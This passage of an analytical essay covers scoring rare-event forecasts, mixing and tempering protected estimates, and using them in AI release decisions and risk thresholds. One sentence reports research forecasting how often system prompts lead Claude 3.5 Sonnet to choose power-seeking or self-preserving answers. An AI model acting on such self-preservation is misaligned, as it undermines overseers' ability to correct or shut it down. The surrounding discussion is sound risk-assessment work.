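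The Brier score can even favor calling an event impossible. *The problem with the Brier score* shows that for an event with a 1 in 10 chance, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 4. It concludes that the Brier score can't be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts, and that the problem gets worse as events get rarer. Serafini and colleagues show that for any event with a chance below 50%, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. They illustrate this with a probability of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%), roughly what one model gave for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. At that probability, a forecast of 0 would be expected to beat a forecast of 0.51%.

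The Brier score still suits a user who loses money in proportion to small absolute errors, because 0.51% is further from 0.1% than 0 is. Serafini and colleagues say that the choice of score should depend on the task, and that the log score may suit an alarm system, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. An agency should therefore choose a score before it tests a protection method, because that choice determines the verdict for any true rate between 0.13% and 0.26%.

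A score that isn't proper can do more damage. Earthquake researchers have ranked forecasts with a "parimutuel gambling" score, in which forecasters bet against each other and share the pot. Serafini and colleagues show that this score is biased when it is used to compare forecasters one at a time with a common reference forecast. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the reference forecast is 4 in 1,000, a forecast of 0 gets the highest score. An agency that used its own protected forecasts as the reference would reward the overconfidence it wanted to guard against.

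### Telling hazards apart

So far every question has had the same forecast, so there were no differences between forecasts for mixing to shrink. Now suppose that 5,000 hazards have a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, another 5,000 have a probability of 1 in a million, and the forecaster gives each hazard its correct probability. Mixing with ε = 0.01 changes these forecasts to 0.599% and 0.500%, which reduces the ratio between them from 1,000 to 1.2.

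A planner who divided a safety budget in proportion to the raw forecasts would spend 99.9% of it on the first group. With the mixed forecasts, 45% would go to hazards that are a thousand times rarer. (A planner who only wants a list of the hundred likeliest hazards loses nothing, because mixing keeps the order.)

The expected log loss for this set is 39.6 nats with the raw forecasts and 43.0 if every hazard is given the average rate of about 1 in 2,000. The mixed forecasts have a loss of 80.7, which is worse than not distinguishing the groups. Tempering with T = 2 keeps the groups much further apart than mixing does, with probabilities that differ by a factor of 31, but it raises the more common hazards to 3.1% and the loss to 178. Keeping hazards distinct and keeping their probabilities accurate are separate problems, and neither method solves both at these settings.

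### What coarser forecasts lost in a tournament

The figures above are calculated from assumed rates. The best evidence from real forecasts is *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, which measured how much worse forecasts became after rounding. It used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments from 2011 to 2015 in which volunteers forecast world events for a US intelligence research agency.

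Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, then wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging. To imitate this kind of vague language in intelligence reports, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With seven equal bins, a forecast of 2% becomes 7.1%. Like clipping, this raises very low forecasts, but it also lowers some others. The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average.

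| Number of bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| 3 | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' averages look very large partly because their original scores were so close to zero. A forecast of 1% for an event that doesn't happen has a Brier score of 0.0001. Moving the forecast to 7.1% multiplies the score by about 50 but adds only 0.005. Their median losses were smaller, at 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%.

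The effect of rounding forecasts near 0 and 1 depended on who made them. When superforecasters gave a probability below about 14%, rounding it to the middle of the bin worsened the Brier score by 85.8% on average, compared with 1.8% for forecasts near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding in the lowest bin worsened the Brier score by 3.4% on average, but the median score improved slightly. Under the log score, their median in that bin improved by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were evidently overconfident at the extremes, so rounding helped them, but it hurt forecasters whose low probabilities were informative.

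That fits the break-even calculation. Moving a forecast from 2% to 7.1% improves the expected log score only if such events happen more than about 4% of the time, and the events that ordinary forecasters put at 2% may well have exceeded that rate. An agency can't tell from the number alone which kind of forecaster produced it.

Jeffrey Friedman, one of the study's co-authors, told the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities (*When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*). But his example of a small difference was 5% against 2%, and 2% is 200 times the working estimate of 1 in 10,000. The study's finest scale is whole percentages, on which that estimate has to become either 0 or 1%. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

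The questions were also about subjects such as elections and missile tests, not very rare events, and people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed. The 380 questions would have been too few to check forecasts of 1 in 10,000, even if the scale had allowed them. Friedman and colleagues add that the participants were volunteers and that the project didn't randomly assign different answer scales. The study is good evidence that coarse protection wastes the work of skilled forecasters on ordinary political questions, but it doesn't show whether any human or machine can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

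Equal bins are a poor choice for rare events because they group 1 in a million with 1 in 20. An agency that wants to avoid false precision could instead round forecasts to the nearest power of ten. For 10,000 questions whose forecasts round to 1 in 10,000, rounding would add at most about 1.5 nats to the total if the original forecasts were right. Mixing would add 46 nats if the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000.

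### Cheaper protection

The simplest remedy is a smaller mixing weight for questions about rare events. For an event with a 10% chance, ε = 0.01 raises the expected log loss of a correct forecast by about 0.0001 nats. For an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance, it raises the loss by 0.0046 nats, over 40 times as much. The table shows two smaller weights and an equal mixture of the forecast and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, all applied to the original 10,000 questions. The last column shows the ratio that remains, after mixing, between the forecasts for hazards of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

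| Method | Total loss at 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100 | Pays above | Remaining ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, ε = 0.002 | 17.8 | 79.1 | 692.2 | 0.042% | 2.0 |
| Mixing, ε = 0.0002 | 10.5 | 87.2 | 853.7 | 0.014% | 10.9 |
| Half base rate | 13.0 | 80.6 | 756.0 | 0.026% | 2.0 |

All three score better than the raw forecast when it is ten times too low, and at most 8 nats worse when it is right. They give up some protection against a hundredfold error, but even the weakest reduces the loss from such an error by 68 nats. The half-and-half mixture does well partly because its base rate is 1 in 1,000, one of the true rates in the test. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would lower the forecast and make an underestimate worse.

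When many outcomes are available, forecasters can use them to choose the weight. *LatENSO v1.0* (2026) describes a system that forecasts El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, by adding a weighted learned correction to a simpler base forecast. The best weight for one accuracy measure was 0.31, but anything from 0.22 to 0.42 did almost as well. Giving the correction its full weight produced bolder forecasts with a negative skill score. The paper calls the extra boldness "overconfidence, not skill", so reducing the weight sacrificed no useful sharpness in this case.

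Catastrophe forecasts have no such record of outcomes, and setting a separate weight for each type of question leaves even fewer events for estimating each weight. If an agency split 10,000 questions evenly into ten types and the true rate were 1 in 1,000, each type would average about one event, and more than a third of the types would have none. The data could support at most a few broad types, with weights chosen before anyone sees the forecasts.

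Earthquake forecasters have found a form of mixing that sacrifices less sharpness. In *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, Kagan (2008) maps where earthquakes are likely in two regions of the western Pacific. He spreads 1% of the expected total, a share he chose ad hoc, evenly over each region so that places with no recent earthquakes still get some probability. The resulting forecasts improve on a random guess by a factor of 5 to 10, or 1.6 to 2.3 nats per earthquake. The even layer lowers the score by at most 0.01 nats per earthquake.

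The layer adds so little loss because it moves probability from one place to another and leaves the expected number of earthquakes unchanged. In the original problem, mixing the forecast for each yes-or-no question with 50% raises the expected number of catastrophes from 1 to 51, and nearly all the added loss comes from the 50 extra catastrophes that don't happen.

Adding a small uniform layer to a detailed forecast can improve its overall score. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) reports that three earthquakes between 1989 and 1993 struck where a detailed model's forecast was about 3 in a million per map cell, compared with 130 in a million for a uniform forecast. A 1% uniform layer would have raised the model's figure to about 4.3 in a million and improved its log score by roughly 1.1 nats over the three earthquakes. At the usual rate of about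 33 such earthquakes in five years, the layer would have lowered the score on the others by about 0.3 nats in total.

An agency could do the same with its hazards by mixing each forecast with the average forecast. In the set with 5,000 hazards at each level, giving the average a 1% weight raises a forecast of 1 in a million to about 6 in a million and leaves the two groups' forecasts 166 times apart. This protects against misjudging which hazards are dangerous but not against underestimating all of them, so the agency would still need a separate allowance for the total.

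Protection also affects which forecaster looks best. *Parameter Estimation Through Ignorance* (2012) points out that blending weather forecasts with the historical average permits sharper forecasts with fewer bad misses. It adds that comparing models without blending is unfair, because the historical average is available to all of them. Suppose model A gives 90% to what happens on 99 questions and one in a million to what happens on the hundredth, while model B gives 80% every time. B has the lower total log loss, 22.3 against 24.2. After mixing both with ε = 0.01, A has the lower loss, 16.2 against 22.7. An agency that chooses a forecaster before adding protection may therefore choose the wrong one.

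### Reporting two numbers

The agency can publish two numbers, because no single number can both preserve the forecaster's distinctions and allow for the chance that the forecaster is wrong. For example: "The model's estimate is 1 in 10,000 (0.01%). With a 0.2% mixing weight for possible error, it is 0.11%." Readers can use the first to compare hazards and the second as a cautious estimate.

Intelligence analysis has separate terms for how likely a statement is to be true (probability) and how sound a basis the analyst has for judging it (confidence), as Friedman and colleagues explain. Most people would give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads with high confidence. In practice, analysts often conflate the two. A 2017 US report on Russian interference in the previous year's election expressed "high confidence" in its judgments without using the probability terms defined in its appendix. Adding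 an allowance for error to a forecast without saying so also conflates them, because a reader who sees only 0.51% can't tell a well-founded estimate from a guess of 1 in 10,000 plus a large allowance.

Keeping both numbers also lets the agency learn which forecasters are better. If it stores only the protected forecasts, a forecaster who says 1 in a million and one who says 1 in 10,000 will have nearly the same record at ε = 0.01. The agency should score each number separately with the ordinary log score. Building the protection into the score instead, as with the floor that Ye and colleagues analyze, would give forecasters a reason to report 0.

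Publishing two estimates leaves room for abuse, since a company defending its product can quote the lower one and a critic the higher. Including the mixing weight and the reason for it makes this harder, because anyone can then calculate one estimate from the other and argue about the weight itself.

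## Protected estimates in decisions about AI systems

A company that publishes both a raw and a protected estimate still has to decide whether to release its AI system, and the decision may depend on which estimate it uses. Few companies have faced this problem, because most base release decisions on what a model can do rather than on the probability that it will cause harm.

### Who gives numbers and who gives words

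Leading developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Jackson, Raman and colleagues reviewed this practice in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), after a workshop with 22 experts. They found that most of the limits in these frameworks are set in words, such as "meaningful uplift" for someone trying to make a biological weapon. The phrase identifies a danger but doesn't specify how much extra risk is too much. Verbal probabilities are also vague. If two developers call a risk "very low", one may mean 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million.

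Lawmakers have quantified the harm but not its likelihood. California's law SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. "Plausibly" is the definition's only reference to probability. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define those methods, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

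Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that assessors search systematically for "defeaters" (reasons the argument might fail) and involve people from outside the company. It also reports that credible numerical confidence is very hard to obtain and that there are no known standard guidelines for assessing it. Readers of a safety case will therefore often not know the chance that its argument is wrong, which is the number that matters most for a small estimate.

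*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects numerical risk limits from older industries. US aviation rules allow at most a 1 in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. An AI catastrophe of that size with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, before any mixing or tempering, would exceed the most lenient of these limits a hundredfold.

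Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to define such limits, but they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that companies use the limits mainly to work out which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and treat any direct comparison between an estimate and a limit as one consideration among several.

### A risk model built from expert guesses

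The research organization SaferAI has tried to supply the missing estimates for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. If 100 attackers each make ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $500,000 in damage, the expected yearly loss is $10 million.

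To find out how AI changes these quantities, the researchers asked experts to estimate each one for attackers with an AI system that could solve security test problems up to a certain difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They answered alone, discussed their answers and then revised them. For all nine models, the researchers also got estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to play five experts with different backgrounds.

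In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together makes such gaps much larger. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the expected loss would be too low by a factor of 37. In the full model, the human experts sometimes expected AI to add more than ten times as much risk as the simulated experts did. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but Murray and colleagues warn that the simulated experts' totals may be systematically too low.

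The simulated experts also gave ranges that were too narrow and too symmetric, which lowers an average even when the best guess is right. The models calculate the average of an unbounded quantity as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose two experts both give $1 million as their best guess for the damage. The first gives a range from zero to $20 million, which makes the average $4 million. The second gives a range from $0.5 million to $2 million, which leaves out the rare, very expensive attacks and makes the average $1.1 million. Murray and colleagues think narrow ranges like the second partly explain the odd result that current AI seemed to reduce the risk in two of the nine models. The other reason was that the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the attackers.

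The human experts' ranges were not always reliable either. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group has a reason to give a wider range. For some of the nine experts, the range widened with their distance from the group's average (a correlation of up to 0.8), but for others the two were barely related (a correlation as low as 0.08).

All these models leave out attacks that nobody listed. When any one of several routes can lead to harm, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on SaferAI's method, combines them as

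P = 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₘ),

where each p is the chance that one route succeeds. Modelers normally include a "leak" term for routes missing from the list, which works like one more route. The paper sets the leak to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that the list may be incomplete. If the listed routes add up to the working estimate of 1 in 10,000, a leak of 0.5% raises the total to 0.51%, the same as uniform mixing with ε = 0.01. A leak of 1 in 100,000 raises it by only a tenth. Choosing the leak is therefore the same judgment as choosing a mixing weight, and a modeler who sets it to zero has decided that no allowance is needed.

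Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many models in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only part of the risk. A lower bound can still help a company compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system's risk is below a limit. No one can check the models against past catastrophes either, because none of the kind they describe has happened. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

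### From a small test to billions of queries

Developers can directly measure one input to such models, how often an AI system gives a harmful answer, but tests include far fewer queries than the system receives in use. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10 million per query, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of missing it, while a billion queries a day will produce about 100 harmful answers a day.

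*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. A model's answers vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer on one try might get a harmful one on another. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it gets a harmful answer. Researchers can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when harmful answers are far too rare to observe by sampling.

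Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse queries than any in the test. The researchers use extreme-value theory to estimate how fast the highest probability grows with the number of queries. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, they assume that −ln(−ln p) increases linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

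Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries shrank the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes that every further tenfold increase will do the same. The exponent is then −2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460, and −1.78 for the worst in 100,000, or about 1 in 60.

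Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries per substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The method uses only the ten worst test queries, so for comparison they also fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries.

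| | Extreme-value method | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the rest must have missed by a factor of far more than 50. The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because the extreme-value forecasts were too low only about a third of the time, compared with half the time for an unbiased method. The log-normal forecasts would usually have given a developer a false sense of security, because the log-normal curve takes its shape from ordinary queries, which provide little information about the worst ones.

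The extreme-value method's advantage over the log-normal was larger when the researchers forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability would exceed a high limit that no test query had exceeded. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 0.76 powers of ten (a factor of about 6) for the extreme-value method and 4.04 (a factor of about 11,000) for the log-normal. The researchers found a similar gap when they forecast how many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

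These forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while a real deployment may be millions of times larger. They also assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) suggests using more precise estimates for single prompts in the extrapolation, which would not remove either limit. To get from the probability of a harmful answer to the probability of a catastrophe, a company also needs to estimate how many people would act on the answer and how often they would succeed.

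### When protection changes the decision

Suppose a company can delay a release, at a cost of C, to do safety work that would prevent a catastrophe costing L. As with any safeguard, this makes sense when the probability of the catastrophe exceeds the cost as a share of the loss:

p > C/L.

If the delay costs $100 million and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. With the working estimate of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the company releases the system. After mixing with ε = 0.01, the estimate is 0.51%, the expected loss is $510 million and the company delays. (If the safety work would only halve the chance of catastrophe, the threshold doubles to 1 in 500, and the two estimates still disagree.)

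The choice of ε alone settles the matter here. Any mixing weight above 0.18% pushes the working estimate over the threshold, and any smaller one leaves it below. Since nobody can measure ε for catastrophes, it helps to ask directly about the doubt it stands for. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong, the total probability exceeds 1 in 1,000 only if a catastrophe would then have more than a 9% chance:

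0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09 ≈ 0.001.

The company's advisers can argue about whether 9% is plausible. It clearly isn't for a system that only sorts mail, but it might be for one that runs a power grid. Anyone who uses a mixing weight of 0.01 is assuming 50% for both systems.

This test differs from the break-even rates for scores. A protected forecast can have a worse expected log score than the raw one and still lead to the better decision, because the score adds up errors at every threshold, while the company's decision depends on only one.

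A large mixing weight can make every system fail a threshold, which is worse than changing one decision. With ε = 0.01, no estimate can be below 0.5%, so even a system that the forecaster considers perfectly safe fails a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Neither more testing nor a safer design can help it pass, so the developer has no reason to pay for either. Avoiding this requires a floor (ε/2) below the threshold, which here means an ε below 0.002. At a limit of 1 in a million, like the lower one in UK nuclear regulation, ε would have to be below 0.000002, and mixing would hardly change the working estimate.

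### Avoiding ruin or estimating it

The cost-loss rule treats a catastrophe like any other large loss. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that this is a mistake when the loss is ruin, because nobody can recover from it. Their example is Russian roulette, where the average winnings are irrelevant to a player who keeps playing, because he will eventually die. Suppose each of 1,000 successive AI releases has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilization. Each release might pass a cost-benefit test, but the chance of surviving all of them is only 37%.

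Taleb and colleagues, who wrote about Covid-19, base their second argument on statistics. In historical data, the tail of pandemic deaths is so heavy that the theoretical average is infinite, so the average of past pandemics doesn't converge as more are added. Even for some distributions with a finite average, 10¹⁴ observations are needed to estimate that average as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution. A forecast of whether deaths will pass some threshold avoids this problem because a probability can't exceed 1, but it leaves out how far past the threshold deaths might go, which determines the harm. For this reason, they dismiss the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks as a "masquerade".

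They conclude that, where survival is at stake, people should demand "evidence of no harm" before going ahead instead of waiting for evidence of harm. Uncertainty strengthens the case for caution. For example, a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off before takeoff. They limit this rule to systemic risks that multiply, as contagion does, and accept that some claims of risk are frivolous. The rule might cover an AI system that copies itself from computer to computer, but it would not cover one that could cause only a single factory explosion.

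Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that someone has to judge how probable a claim is to decide whether it is frivolous. Without that judgment, anybody who can tell a story about the end of the world gets a veto over any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They add that the tournaments never aimed to measure extreme risks. The organizers chose questions that would resolve soon, to give analysts quick feedback, and events that seemed 10% to 90% likely, so that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard.

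Under one proposal, forecasters try to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones as accurately as they can, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. In the proposal's illustration, superforecasters who catch 50% of real threats also raise false alarms in 16% of harmless cases. To catch 99%, they have to accept false alarms in 90% of harmless cases. For ordinary forecasters, the false-alarm rates at the same two detection rates are 31% and 96%.

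Those figures can show how much a precautionary policy depends on the probability that a system is dangerous. Suppose one AI system in 1,000 is dangerous. Moving from the 50% setting to the 99% setting raises the superforecasters' chance of catching it by 49 percentage points, but also stops about 740 more harmless systems. That is worthwhile only if missing the dangerous system would do more than about 1,500 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. If one system in a million were dangerous, the ratio would have to exceed about 1.5 million. A policymaker who chooses the 99% setting is therefore making an assumption, stated or not, about how common dangerous systems are.

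The ruin argument also depends on the probability estimate. If each of the 1,000 releases had a 1 in a million chance of ending civilization instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving them all would be 99.9% instead of 37%. Treating the loss as infinite would make the threshold C/L zero, so every system with any risk would fail. It would also give the company no way to choose when delay has a small chance of ruin too, for example because the system might have helped to stop a pandemic. The company could then choose only by comparing the two probabilities.

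Tetlock and colleagues concede much of the statistical point. They expect the benefit of their training methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but don't know how quickly. Their false-alarm rates come from ordinary political questions and may not hold for catastrophes. So a precautionary policy needs probability judgments that nobody has shown how to make well. This is a good reason to set a low probability threshold for acting against ruinous losses, though it doesn't justify refusing to estimate the probability.

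### Caution in the estimate or in the threshold

A cautious regulator can raise the estimate or lower the threshold. Koessler and colleagues put the "margin of safety" in the threshold and suggest a larger margin for severe or irreversible harm. Dutch nuclear rules similarly lower the acceptable probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates, which would put the caution in the estimate instead.

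For one decision with one threshold, the two approaches are interchangeable. A mixed estimate exceeds a threshold t exactly when the raw estimate exceeds

(t − ε/2) / (1 − ε).

Other adjustments that preserve the order of forecasts also have the same effect as changing the threshold for raw estimates. For each adjustment, the table shows the threshold for raw estimates that is equivalent to a threshold of 1 in 1,000 for adjusted estimates.

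| Adjustment | Equivalent limit on the raw estimate | Does 1 in 10,000 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Half weight on a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Mixing, ε = 0.0002 | 1 in 1,111 | Yes |
| Mixing, ε = 0.001 | About 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
| Tempering, T = 2 | About 1 in a million | No |
| Mixing, ε = 0.01 | No estimate passes | No |

Averaging an estimate with a base rate equal to the threshold never changes the decision, even if it changes the estimate a lot. Tempering estimates with T = 2 has roughly the same effect as squaring the threshold. If a regulator tempers the estimates this way and sets a limit of 1 in 1,000, the limit on the original estimates is about 1 in a million. The regulator might adopt this stricter limit without noticing, even if they would hesitate to announce it.

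Mixing and cautious thresholds have different effects when several decisions depend on one estimate. Mixing with ε = 0.01 makes a threshold of 1 in 1,000 impossible to meet, but it only tightens a threshold of 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200. The resulting safety margin is largest for cheap safeguards and smallest for expensive ones, though nobody chose either margin. If the regulator makes the thresholds more cautious instead, it can set each margin separately and keep the raw estimates for comparing hazards and scoring the forecaster.

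However, a single lower threshold treats equal estimates alike even when the evidence behind them differs. Suppose two systems both have a raw estimate of 1 in 10,000, one based on years of use in similar conditions and the other on a new, untested argument. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a catastrophe would then have a 20% chance, the second system's probability of catastrophe is about 0.2%, so its raw estimate is too low. The estimate should include this kind of doubt, while the threshold should reflect how much worse it is to miss a catastrophe than to delay a harmless product, which is a question of values.

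Keeping the two apart also prevents double counting. If a developer reports ten times its best estimate to be safe, and the regulator unknowingly adds a second margin by dividing the threshold by ten, the best estimate has to be 100 times lower than the original limit. The threshold's scope also matters. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total risk, about the sum of the three. Someone who splits an AI threshold among several kinds of catastrophe has to split the allowance for error too.

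Company incentives complicate the choice. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives it a reason to produce a low estimate. Lowering the threshold strengthens that incentive. Heavy mixing nearly removes it, because cutting a raw estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the mixed one only from 0.60% to 0.51%. For the same reason, it also nearly removes the reward for real safety improvements. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead check the estimates, require outside assessors, or have different people estimate each step toward a catastrophe so that no one person controls the result.

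A regulator can respond to these estimates with more than a yes or no. Many industries use two limits, one above which a risk is unacceptable and a lower one below which it needs no further action. Between them, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose AI system crosses a threshold could likewise be required to tell its board or the regulator, or to run further tests. A regulator could use the raw and protected estimates in a similar way. The company would delay the release if both were above the threshold and go ahead if both were below it. If only the protected estimate were above it, outside assessors would examine the argument behind the raw estimate before the release. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and ε = 0.002, the working estimate would need this review, because it is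 0.01% raw and 0.11% protected. At that ε no system could go ahead without a review, since the floor equals the threshold. With ε = 0.001, systems with raw estimates below about 1 in 2,000 could go ahead without one.
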